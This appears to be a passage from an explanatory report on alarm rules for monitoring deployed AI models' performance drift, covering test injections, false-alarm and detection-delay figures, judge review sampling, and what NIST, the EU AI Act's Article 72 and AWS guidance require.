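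The team then adds known changes to stable data. For the ramp, it marks one randomly chosen passing reply as a violation on day 1, two on day 2, and so on. This tests only the limits. To test the judge as well, the team can replace those replies with real violations from its archive and have the judge score them.

The injected changes should include steps, one-day spikes and ramps of different speeds, all starting at random times. For each type, the team records the detection delay, the lead time and the share of changes missed. With 200 runs, a measured detection rate of 90% is accurate to within about four percentage points. The team should set the alarm limits using one part of the record and test them on another.

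An alarm raised before the injected change counts as false, even if it looks like an early warning. Li compared the new method with a common one that repeats a statistical test on a rolling window after every observation. The common method raised false alarms in 75% of streams with no change, and 16 of its 60 apparent detections came before the change.

A low false-alarm rate doesn't guarantee early warning either. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) reports a back-test on a small question-answering model. From step 200, the test included more and more questions that the model couldn't answer. The true error risk passed its permitted level at step 280. False alarms stayed within the 15% target, but the proposed monitor fired around step 500 and a comparison method around step 530, both more than 200 steps after the breach.

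After launch, the team needs to keep checking the judge. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends that people review flagged cases to estimate false alarms and a sample of unflagged cases to estimate misses. Suppose reviewers check all 20 flagged replies and 200 of the 980 unflagged ones, and find one missed violation among the 200. Each sampled reply represents 4.9 unflagged replies, so the estimate is about five missed violations among the 980.

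### What official guidance asks for

Neither NIST's 2026 report on monitoring nor the EU's monitoring duty specifies a trend alarm. Rao and colleagues describe NIST workshops where participants wanted performance baselines and "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or correction. Participants also said it was often unclear what to do after detecting an anomaly, how often to monitor and who should act on the results. The tiered rule specifies all three for one metric, but NIST hasn't endorsed it.

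The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to monitor them. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 72*, providers must actively collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to check whether it still complies with the Act. The monitoring must be proportionate to the risks and follow a written plan that is part of the system's technical documentation. The article doesn't specify a metric, a limit or a type of alarm. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to adopt guidance with a template for the plan, and that guidance could be more specific.

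AWS's commercial guidance, *RAIMON01-BP02 Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection*, goes slightly further by recommending trend analysis alongside control charts and change-point detection. It advises teams to build the baseline from production data that includes busy periods, quiet periods and seasonal patterns. But it doesn't suggest a slope limit, a false-alarm budget or a response deadline.
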